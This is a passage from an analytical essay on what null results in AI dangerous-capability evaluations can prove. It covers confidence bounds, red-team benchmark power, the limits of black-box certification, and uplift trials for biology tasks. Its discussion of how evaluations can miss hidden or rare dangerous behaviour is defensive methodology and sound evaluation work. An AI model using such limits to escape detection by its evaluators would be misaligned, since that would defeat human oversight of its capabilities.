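| 299 | 1.0% | 1% | 5% |

Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 attempts. (The bound is one-sided, like a non-inferiority test, so it matches the upper end of a 90% interval. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, or 17% after 20 failures.)

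*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to well-known series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. No patient in any of the series died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on that risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch called it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare such an operation "the method of choice" based on one series.

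The bound is an upper limit, and it is a mistake to use it as an estimate. Drug regulators recommend the rule of three for certain side effects that doctors reported only after the drug went on sale. If none of the 300 patients in the trials had the reaction, it gets a frequency of 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make an unobserved reaction look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when the bound is used in a later calculation, and recommends a Bayesian estimate based on what is already known about the risk. Supposedly neutral priors are a poor substitute for that knowledge because they give different answers. After 20 failures, a flat prior gives an average success rate of 4.5%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives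 2.4%.

When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The formula accounts only for the number of patients. For a model, the bound applies only to the prompts, tools and effort the testers used, and a capable model can fail many times in a row if the elicitation is weak.

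### Why a 1% success rate can matter

A model that succeeds 1% of the time is of little use to someone with one chance at a task, but users can often run a model again. With 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 tries also give a 63% chance.

Retrying is most useful when it is easy to tell which attempt worked. A program meant to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't. Someone with a hundred laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, would still have to find it, perhaps by testing each for weeks.

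For tasks of the first kind, evaluators need many more attempts than users are likely to make. Suppose a model fails n times in testing and a user then tries n times. At the highest success rate the test does not rule out, the user has a 95% chance of at least one success. To rule out a chance of success above 10% for a user who tries 100 times, evaluators would need about 2,840 failures in a row.

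### Absence as a hypothesis to test

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, turned this reasoning into a formal test. They start from a safety threshold p₀, the success rate at which the capability would matter to policy, and test

$$H_0: p \ge p_0 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: p < p_0$$

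This is the non-inferiority test again, with p₀ as the margin. If the model never succeeds, evaluators can reject H₀ at the 5% level exactly when the bound from the previous table is no higher than p₀.

The test can also allow some successes. With a threshold of 1%, evaluators can plan 299 attempts and allow no successes, or plan 473 and allow one. Both plans have at most a 5% chance of false reassurance, but the longer one has more power, meaning a better chance of correctly concluding that the capability is absent. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a model passes the shorter test 74% of the time and the longer one 92%.

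Evaluators have to choose between the plans in advance. If they start with 299 attempts, see one success, and then extend the run to 473 hoping to see no more, the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% success rate rises from 5% to 7.6%.

A sequential test lets evaluators check results as they arrive without inflating the error rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running likelihood ratio. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and accept a 5% risk of clearing an unsafe model and a 10% risk of failing to clear a safe one. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluators declare the capability absent if the ratio reaches 18 and give up that claim if it falls to about 0.1. If the model never succeeds, they finish after 320 attempts, compared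 with 473 for the fixed plan. Each success means they need about 254 more failures to reach 18. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the sequential version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

Evaluators usually test for several capabilities, which gives them several chances to be wrong. If a model sits exactly at the threshold on ten independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will wrongly clear the model. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the error rate by the number of tests, so a 1% threshold requires 528 failures per capability instead of 299. Simes's orders the p-values and gives the larger ones a looser cut-off. Neither correction is necessary if the developer's only claim is that all ten capabilities are absent, and the developer makes it only if all ten tests clear the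 model. As with the two one-sided tests for equivalence, the claim can then be false only if a test clears the model when it should not have.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Where a developer has stated no p₀, this result depends on which threshold is inferred, since a finding that looks underpowered at 1% might be adequate at 10%. At 1%, any evaluation with fewer than 299 attempts is underpowered.

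### How far a clean result should shift the odds

In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a reader's mind, rather than reaching a verdict as a test does. Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output, so p here is the share of prompts that succeed.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is some worrying value p and that it is only half as high. After n prompts and no harmful output, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is

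$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n \approx e^{np/2}$$

At the worrying rate, testers should expect np harmful outputs. A test that finds none is informative if np is several and nearly worthless if it is less than one. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts, so testers should expect about five harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and about half of one at 0.1%.

The table converts Kaur's figures for a benchmark of that size into odds.

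| Rates compared | No harmful output in 520 | One harmful output in 520 | Clean prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate | 458 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate | 918 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the higher rate | 46,049 |

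A clean result and a single harmful output shift the odds by the same amount when p is about 0.7/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. A clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output only when p is above this rate. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who consider safety benchmarks close to worthless. In Kaur's example, where p is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output.

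That example is less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate. If the higher rate is 1%, five harmful outputs would be more typical of it than one, so a single harmful output is evidence for the lower rate, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it. When a single harmful output does favour the higher rate, a clean result outweighs it only if that rate is between 0.13% and 0.27% for this benchmark. Kaur mentions the change of direction, but it is easy to miss in the headline claim.

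The comparison also assumes that both hypotheses allow some harmful outputs. If the question is instead whether the model can produce a particular output at all, one reproducible success nearly settles it, but failing every attempt barely changes the odds if even a capable model would rarely produce that output.

### The rates that no affordable benchmark can reach

Kaur's more important result concerns rare harms. The number of prompts required grows in proportion to 1/p, so for any testing budget there is a harm rate below which even a perfect score tells the testers too little. To shift the odds by a factor K with at most N prompts, again comparing p with half of p, the rate has to be at least about

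$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{2 \ln K}{N}$$

With 100,000 prompts and a modest target of 2 to 1, the minimum rate is 1.4 in 100,000, or about one output in 72,000. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given budget. For harms rarer than the minimum, Kaur advises evaluators to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on another kind of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

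The size of K depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the evidence has to reach 100 to 1. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

Testers can also raise the rate itself by scoring borderline answers as harmful or by using a more skilled attack. But a higher rate helps only if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A single failure then favours "acceptable" by a factor of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

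Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds that much at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its scoring counts harmless answers, one failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five would raise them less than one failure of the first campaign. Both campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models, so a developer who reports only that rate leaves out the success rate against acceptable models, which readers need to judge how much evidence a failure provides.

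The unit of counting also changes. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, ideally with a different expert.

Kaur chose all these rates to illustrate the method, and admits that the mathematics is elementary and that real estimates of harm rates are scarce. The rate q₀ is especially hard to estimate, because doing so requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Still, the basic pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A few hundred independent prompts give useful evidence about a harm rate of 1% but almost none about a rate of 0.01%.

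### Ten tasks, thirty attempts each

All of these calculations assume independent attempts. Writing a good task takes much more work than running a model again, so evaluators often run a few tasks many times. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks 30 times each and never succeeds. 300 independent failures would suggest a success rate below 1%. But tasks differ in difficulty, and a model that has failed a task 29 times will probably fail it again, so the thirtieth failure adds little evidence.

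Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which they owe to Leslie Kish. For n attempts in groups of m, with correlation ρ between attempts in the same group, the effective number of attempts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0, all the tasks are equally hard and every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 1, the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, so each task counts as one attempt. With ρ at 0.5, the 300 attempts count as 300/15.5, or about 19, independent attempts. Repeating the tasks more times adds almost nothing, because no task can count as more than 1/ρ attempts, which is two. Even a thousand attempts at each task would count as fewer than 20 in total.

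A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme for language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Those models were judging answers rather than attempting dangerous tasks, so the figures may not apply to such tasks, but they give no reason to assume that repeated attempts are independent.

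Putting 19 attempts into the formula gives an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate. Kaur cautions that this substitution is only a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which success rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution. With ρ at 0.5, its bound is 7.4%. With ρ at 1, both methods treat the data as ten failures, and the bound is 26%. The same 300 failures can therefore give a bound anywhere from 1% to 26%, depending on the value of ρ, which the evaluators have to supply.

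Evaluators can't estimate the correlation between attempts at the same task from results that are all failures. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines this correlation as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks. If every score is zero, that share is zero divided by zero. Clustered standard errors, which Evan Miller recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), are the usual remedy when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, but they also come out as zero. Evaluators can use a correlation estimated from easier tasks or from a stronger model that sometimes succeeds, though the correlation may differ on the hard tasks. The safe course is to assume a correlation of 1 and count tasks instead of attempts.

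A better design is to draw 300 tasks at random and run each once, which gives the 1% bound without assuming anything about the correlation. But the tasks must be drawn independently. If a 520-prompt benchmark contained 25 variants of each template, a correlation of only 0.1 between variants would make it equivalent to about 153 independent prompts.

Treating repeated measurements as independent is an old mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls it "sacrificial pseudoreplication", a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. This mistake can make a published result impossible to interpret. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt,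 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The harm rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, is therefore unknown. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate with both counts stated exactly, and none with the information about correlation needed to interpret it.

### What black-box testing cannot certify

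With enough independent attempts, evaluators can push the upper bound on the success rate as low as they like, but they still cannot show that no input would bring out the behaviour. In another ICML paper, *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove this limit for evaluators who can query a model but not look inside it.

A numerical example shows how their proof works. Suppose a model's inputs are strings of 40 binary digits, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. An evaluator can test a million of them, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers, and must estimate how many of all the possible inputs would make the model fail. A coin toss decides whether the evaluator gets a model that never fails or one that fails on a single block of 274,877 consecutive inputs at a random position.

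1. A million queries have at most a one in four chance of hitting the block.
2. So at least three times in four, the evaluator sees a million correct answers whichever model it is, and has to give the same estimate either way.
3. No estimate is within 137,438 of both 0 and 274,877, so it is wrong by more than that for at least one of the models.
4. The evaluator therefore makes an error that large at least three-eighths of the time.

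The faulty model can be simple, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers, so knowing that the model is small does not help the evaluator. The same argument applies if the block contains the inputs that bring out a dangerous capability.

This is compatible with the rule of three. The hidden block makes up one input in 4 million, so someone who drew inputs at random would rarely hit it, and a bound of 1% on the failure rate would be correct. Wu and colleagues say that random sampling supports conclusions about average performance whatever the model is like inside. Their theorem concerns the stronger claim that failures are absent or few across all inputs. The difference matters when users don't choose inputs at random, because someone who is looking for the block, or has learned where it is, can use it every time.

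The theorem is a worst-case result. Wu and colleagues prove it for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and expect but do not prove something similar for neural networks. They also show that testing works well when evaluators know that the model computes some parity function. A parity function reports whether a chosen set of digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs will expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Testing works here because the evaluators know how the model's behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on others, but that knowledge is limited for large language models.

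### Which tasks does the sample represent?

The 1% bound is correct for the model's average success rate on the ten tasks with 30 failures each. It holds however much the tasks differ in difficulty, because for a given average, such differences only make 300 failures in a row less likely. The wider bounds, from 7% to 26%, apply to other tasks of the same kind and assume that the ten are a random sample of them. These wider bounds are the relevant ones for a policy that calls for safeguards when a model can help with cyberattacks, because such a policy concerns tasks beyond the ten tested.

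Statisticians usually state that assumption. Following Miller, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats each question's average score as a draw from a "super-population" of questions. But nobody has a list of all possible cyberattacks to draw from. Evaluators write tasks they can score and run safely, and those may differ systematically from the tasks an attacker would choose.

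A larger sample does not help if it comes from a different population than the one where the danger lies. Kaur notes that a model could be harmless on almost everything in a benchmark but harmful on almost everything users ask. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use, which their designers never intended them to resemble. Whether they resemble real attacks is unknown, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

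Evaluators have disagreed about whether they can set an upper bound on a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to do so among the fundamental limitations of evaluation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound. The developer measures the model's best performance on a proxy task, then extrapolates to the score the model could reach on some measure of risk in actual use. The formulas in this section can bound performance on the proxy task, but the extrapolation needs a separate argument.

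One such argument does not require a random sample. Redwood Research suggests proxy tasks that include easier components of the dangerous task. If a model cannot do a step, it cannot do the whole task by any route that includes that step, so failure on a few well-chosen components can be more informative than failure on hundreds of full-length tasks. The evaluators have to show that the step is necessary, and that it is easier for the model as well as for people. A model might fail at a step that any technician finds simple and still succeed at the whole task by a route the evaluators did not think of.

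## What does it show when people with an AI model do no better than people without it?

A model may help a person do a task that it fails on its own, or it may pass the task but be useless to someone who can't follow its advice. Evaluators therefore also run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. When the people with the model do no better, the result is as ambiguous as a drug trial's finding of no difference.

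### The first null results

In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological attack. Half had only the internet, and half also had a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards than the public one. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

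OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". But "at most" is a claim about an upper limit, which needs a confidence interval or an equivalence test. With about 25 people per group, an ordinary test has 80% power only for differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had also made significance harder to reach by correcting for the number of comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged in its notes that total accuracy, tested alone and without the correction, would have been significant. Such corrections guard against false claims of a benefit, but in a study looking for harm they make it more likely that a real harm is missed.

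RAND, an American research institute, had published a study a few days earlier. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 36 people in teams of three planned an attack, using either the internet alone or the internet plus one of two language models. Teams with one model produced slightly worse plans than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other produced slightly better ones, but neither difference was significant. In its announcement, RAND said that current AI "does not meaningfully increase risk" of a biological attack.

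The twelve teams were split across three conditions, so each condition had only about four. A comparison that small has 80% power only for a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a very large effect. The models were also public versions, which often refused to help. The serious flaws that graders found in the plans were better grounds for reassurance, because that finding doesn't depend on comparing the groups.

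Both studies tested planning, not laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten novices do a standard genetic-engineering exercise in a laboratory, some with access to ChatGPT provided by OpenAI. The novices with ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a study that splits ten people evenly into two groups and counts successes, even three successes in one group and none in the other is not a significant difference.

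### The Active Site trial

The largest study of this kind is the Active Site trial, whose forecasts came up earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly assigned 76 novices to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups worked with harmless materials, and their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

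The trial followed medical practice closely. Hong and colleagues registered the design and the main outcome before the participants started, and registered a detailed analysis plan before anyone knew which results belonged to which group. An independent statistician randomised the participants. Two couriers collected samples and mixed the groups' samples together, so the scorers could not tell which group a sample came from. But the participants knew whether they had a chatbot.

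Hong and colleagues made two changes to their plan before unblinding and disclosed both in the paper, as CONSORT recommends. They replaced the test they had registered, which is unreliable when successes are rare, with Fisher's exact test. They also lowered the threshold for success on one task because participants had received too little material to reach the original one.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value was 0.759. The p-value looks large because the researchers tested only for a benefit from the models, and the group with models did slightly worse.

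### How the trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group gave 90% power. Forecasters surveyed separately gave lower median estimates of 12% and 27%. At those rates, the same formula and group size would have given about 76% power.

The error was mostly in two of the three tasks. The planners assumed that 53% of people without models would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they assumed 58.5% for molecular cloning and 42% for virus production, and the actual figures were about 18% and 12%. (Hong and colleagues write that success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, which seems inconsistent with the 53% in their calculation.) Participants had to succeed at all three tasks, so the two overestimates compounded.

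Hong and colleagues put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, given the 6.6% completion rate seen in the internet group. Those odds ratios would raise the completion rate to about 12% and 17%, which are risk ratios of about 1.9 and 2.6. The true power may be lower, because Fisher's exact test is conservative when successes are rare. A rough calculation for that test gives power closer to 25% and 60%.

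The odds ratios of 2 and 3 do not come from the trial's result, so this power calculation is not the worthless "observed power" described earlier. It shows that non-significance alone is weak evidence against a doubling of the odds, and the trial's confidence interval is more informative.

### Which uplifts does the result exclude?

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which looks for a difference, and did not set an equivalence margin. But their counts still show how large an uplift the trial rules out. The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that the true uplift is at least a given size, calculated with the same statistical method as the published interval.

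| Uplift in completing all three core tasks | p-value for an uplift at least this large | Excluded at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.07 | No |
| Threefold | 0.014 | Yes |
| Fivefold | under 0.001 | Yes |

So the trial rules out a threefold or fivefold uplift in this setting, but not a twofold one. The upper limit for a one-sided test at 5% is about 2.2, which is lower than the paper's 2.62 because it is the upper end of a 90% interval instead of a 95% one.

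The exclusion of a threefold uplift depends on the results of a few people. If two more people in the model group had finished, for a total of six against five in the group without the model, the one-sided limit would have risen to about 3.0 and the upper end of the 95% interval to about 3.5. A fivefold uplift would still have been clearly excluded.

This reading was also made after the results were known, so someone could choose a margin of 3 to reassure the public or 2 to alarm it. Vaccaro and colleagues' example of a fivefold uplift is slightly easier to defend as a margin, because they gave it without reference to this trial.

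The answer also depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. In points, the difference between the groups was −1.4, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That excludes both the 21.6-point increase the planners had hoped to detect and the 15-point increase the forecasters' medians implied. As a ratio, however, the planned effect was only 2.15, which is inside the ratio's interval. It is therefore fair to call the trial "underpowered" if the concern is a doubling of a small risk, but less fair if the concern is that a large share of novices could suddenly do this work. Even in points, the trial cannot exclude the 2-point increase from the earlier sketch based on outbreak forecasts.

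### The smaller successes

The clearest sign that the models helped is in cell culture. Among everyone randomised, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a risk ratio of 1.25 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.62, p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also analysed the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a risk ratio of 1.28 (interval 1.02 to 1.63, p = 0.025).

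The two estimates are nearly the same, so the fact that only one is significant is no reason to think that the models help diligent people and not others. The paper's discussion says that access to models "did improve" performance on this task. That is a bit strong, given that there were four secondary outcomes and no correction for testing all of them. But the model group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so a small real benefit seems more likely than none.

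The pattern also holds within tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher success rate than the control group on 21 of them. (Active Site, in its own summary of the trial, counts 16 steps out of 17.) These counts overstate the evidence because the steps are far from independent. Someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a modest lead at the beginning shows up again at each later step. The task-by-task analysis, which allows for this, puts the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%. That is decent evidence of some benefit, but it leaves largely open whether the benefit is big enough to matter.

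### Two intervals that end at 2.62

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the data to also combine all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results on each task to make the estimates for the others more precise. This brings the number of reported ratios to three, and two of their intervals happen to end at the same number.

| Estimate | What it refers to | Ratio | 95% interval |
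|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, planned | Completing all three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Pooled model, after the fact | Completing all three core tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Pooled model, after the fact | Success at one "typical" new task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first interval is based on nine successes. The third is a credible interval for the ratio on a hypothetical task. If the statistical model and its prior are right, the ratio has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The 2.62 they share is a coincidence, so a reader who sees "effects above 2.6 are unlikely" needs to check which interval the claim is based on.

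Active Site's summary adds to the confusion because it gives the raw completion rates and then a best estimate that uplift "lies between 0.69x and 2.4x". That range is the middle row of the table, but it reads like the trial's own interval.

The estimate for the core tasks moves from below 1 to above 1 because the pooled statistical model draws on the tasks where the group with the AI model was ahead. Pooling is reasonable if AI help works in roughly the same way across tasks. Otherwise, it carries a benefit in cell culture over to tasks where there was none. Hong and colleagues' alternative statistical models gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

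A limit on the uplift for one task also doesn't limit the uplift for a whole project. If three tasks were independent and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of success at all three would rise by a factor of 2.9. In the planning figures, increases of 9%, 46% and 50% on the separate tasks combine to more than a doubling overall.

### What the trial's own team made of it

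Active Site says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", with signs of modest help on individual tasks. This is about right, and better worded than the announcements of 2024. I disagree only with the statement that the results "suggest a positive trend", because the main outcome went slightly the other way.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed the null result in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models. He considers it informative because it surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and because the trial measured how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. If a later trial finds an increase of, say, 15 percentage points, policymakers will have a baseline to compare it with.

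But Righetti does not think the trial settles whether the models are safe. The trial measured both the models and the participants' skill in using them, and that skill was uneven. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Righetti thinks such trials may underestimate what people could do after months of practice or with better tools, but says nobody yet knows whether they underestimate or overestimate it.

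In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a strong benefit as well as with none. Hong and colleagues take the result as an argument against a simple link between use and success, but the interval is too wide to support that. They are more careful about the trial as a whole, and warn against using it to estimate the worst that current models could enable.

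Righetti also draws practical lessons from the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. Developers launched four new frontier models during that time, and no company will delay a release for that long. He therefore proposes running trials about every six months, separately from releases, and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. Between trials, society would rely on being able to tighten safeguards later, which he acknowledges doesn't help when a model's release can't be reversed.

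### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics accept the trial's result but think novices were the wrong people to test. They argue that people who already know some biology can ask better questions and notice bad answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If regulators wait until novices show uplift, they may be years late. The critics also point out that the people behind past attacks often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army laboratory.

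The obvious reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause mass death. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. A willing expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice for the two groups to pose equal risk. The ratio could be that high if novices almost never succeed, which is roughly what the trial found for a simplified version of the work. The calculation also leaves out everyone in between, such as people with a bachelor's degree in biology and a lot of practice with AI models.

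There is little evidence on whether experts gain more from AI models than novices do. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as students', but neither increase was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and says that uplift may depend on what users already know. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect, but they recruited only people with almost no such experience, so their trial could hardly have detected a difference.

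Testing experts is harder because they are scarce and differ so much from one another that two small groups may not be comparable. One proposal is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with a model and a similar one without it, in random order, and so serves as their own control. However, it is hard to find two equally difficult tasks where doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second.

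### Why novices did better at a computer

Eight days after Hong and colleagues reported their results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large uplift among novices. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. On a virology troubleshooting test, those with models scored 0.277 and those with only the internet scored 0.051.

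The paper's main finding is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study is also smaller than it looks, because ten people answered most of the questions, switching between having models and not having them, and another 47 did the longer coding tasks. Novices with models beat experts on three of four tests, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the virology test.

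None of this eliminates the uplift. The two studies measured different things, and the small size of Active Site's trial can't alone explain their different results, because an uplift of three and a half times is outside the trial's interval.

At a computer, the model can often do the whole task. On most of the tests, the best models working alone outscored the novices using them, so a novice could gain a lot just by copying the answer. About 80% of the participants with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. In a laboratory, a participant can't just copy an answer, but has to turn the advice into a physical result, notice when it goes wrong and try again, and then do the same for two more tasks. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, and the model group did better on that task. The models often gave wrong answers about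 molecular cloning, and the group had no advantage there.

The one exception in Zhang and colleagues' study fits this explanation only loosely. On a long virology design problem, novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to add because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. They call the two scores "statistically similar", but only 15 people attempted the problem, which gives 80% power only for a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to help. The result is inconclusive, and it would be a mistake to count it as a second null result alongside Active Site's.

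*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It points to a case that neither study covers, in which a novice designs an experiment with a model and pays a commercial laboratory, perhaps a largely automated one, to run it. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, and the computer-based result would be the more relevant of the two.

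### Newer models

Both studies used models from mid-2025. Researchers have mostly tested newer models on planning. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, although none of the plans was fully workable. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using this year's models. The upper limit from Active Site's trial does not apply to these newer models.

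A repeat of the trial would need more participants, or tasks that more people can complete without a model. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, the trial needs about 350 people per group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of that rate. If more time or simpler tasks raised the rate to 20%, about 86 per group would be enough.

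## How do we know the test could have detected the capability?

A larger trial narrows the confidence interval, but this doesn't help much if the study would have produced nearly the same result whether or not the effect was real. If half the patients in a drug trial never take their pills, enrolling more patients only gives a more precise estimate of a diluted effect. Likewise, if a bug stops a model from running its own code, repeating the evaluation a thousand times won't show what the model can do.

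### Assay sensitivity

Such a study lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, explains what undermines assay sensitivity and how investigators can check for it.

A trial that finds a difference has thereby shown that it could find one. A trial that finds no difference gives no such proof.

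Carelessness tends to make treatments look alike. Patients skip doses, take other medicines on the side, turn out not to have the disease, or would have recovered anyway. Assessors who know that everyone is on an active drug may rate everyone as improved. In a trial that looks for a difference, these faults hurt the company running it, which therefore has a strong reason to prevent them. In a non-inferiority trial they help the company, and the FDA warns that the incentive to prevent them is much weaker. (Faults that add random scatter are an exception. They widen the confidence interval, which makes non-inferiority harder to show.)

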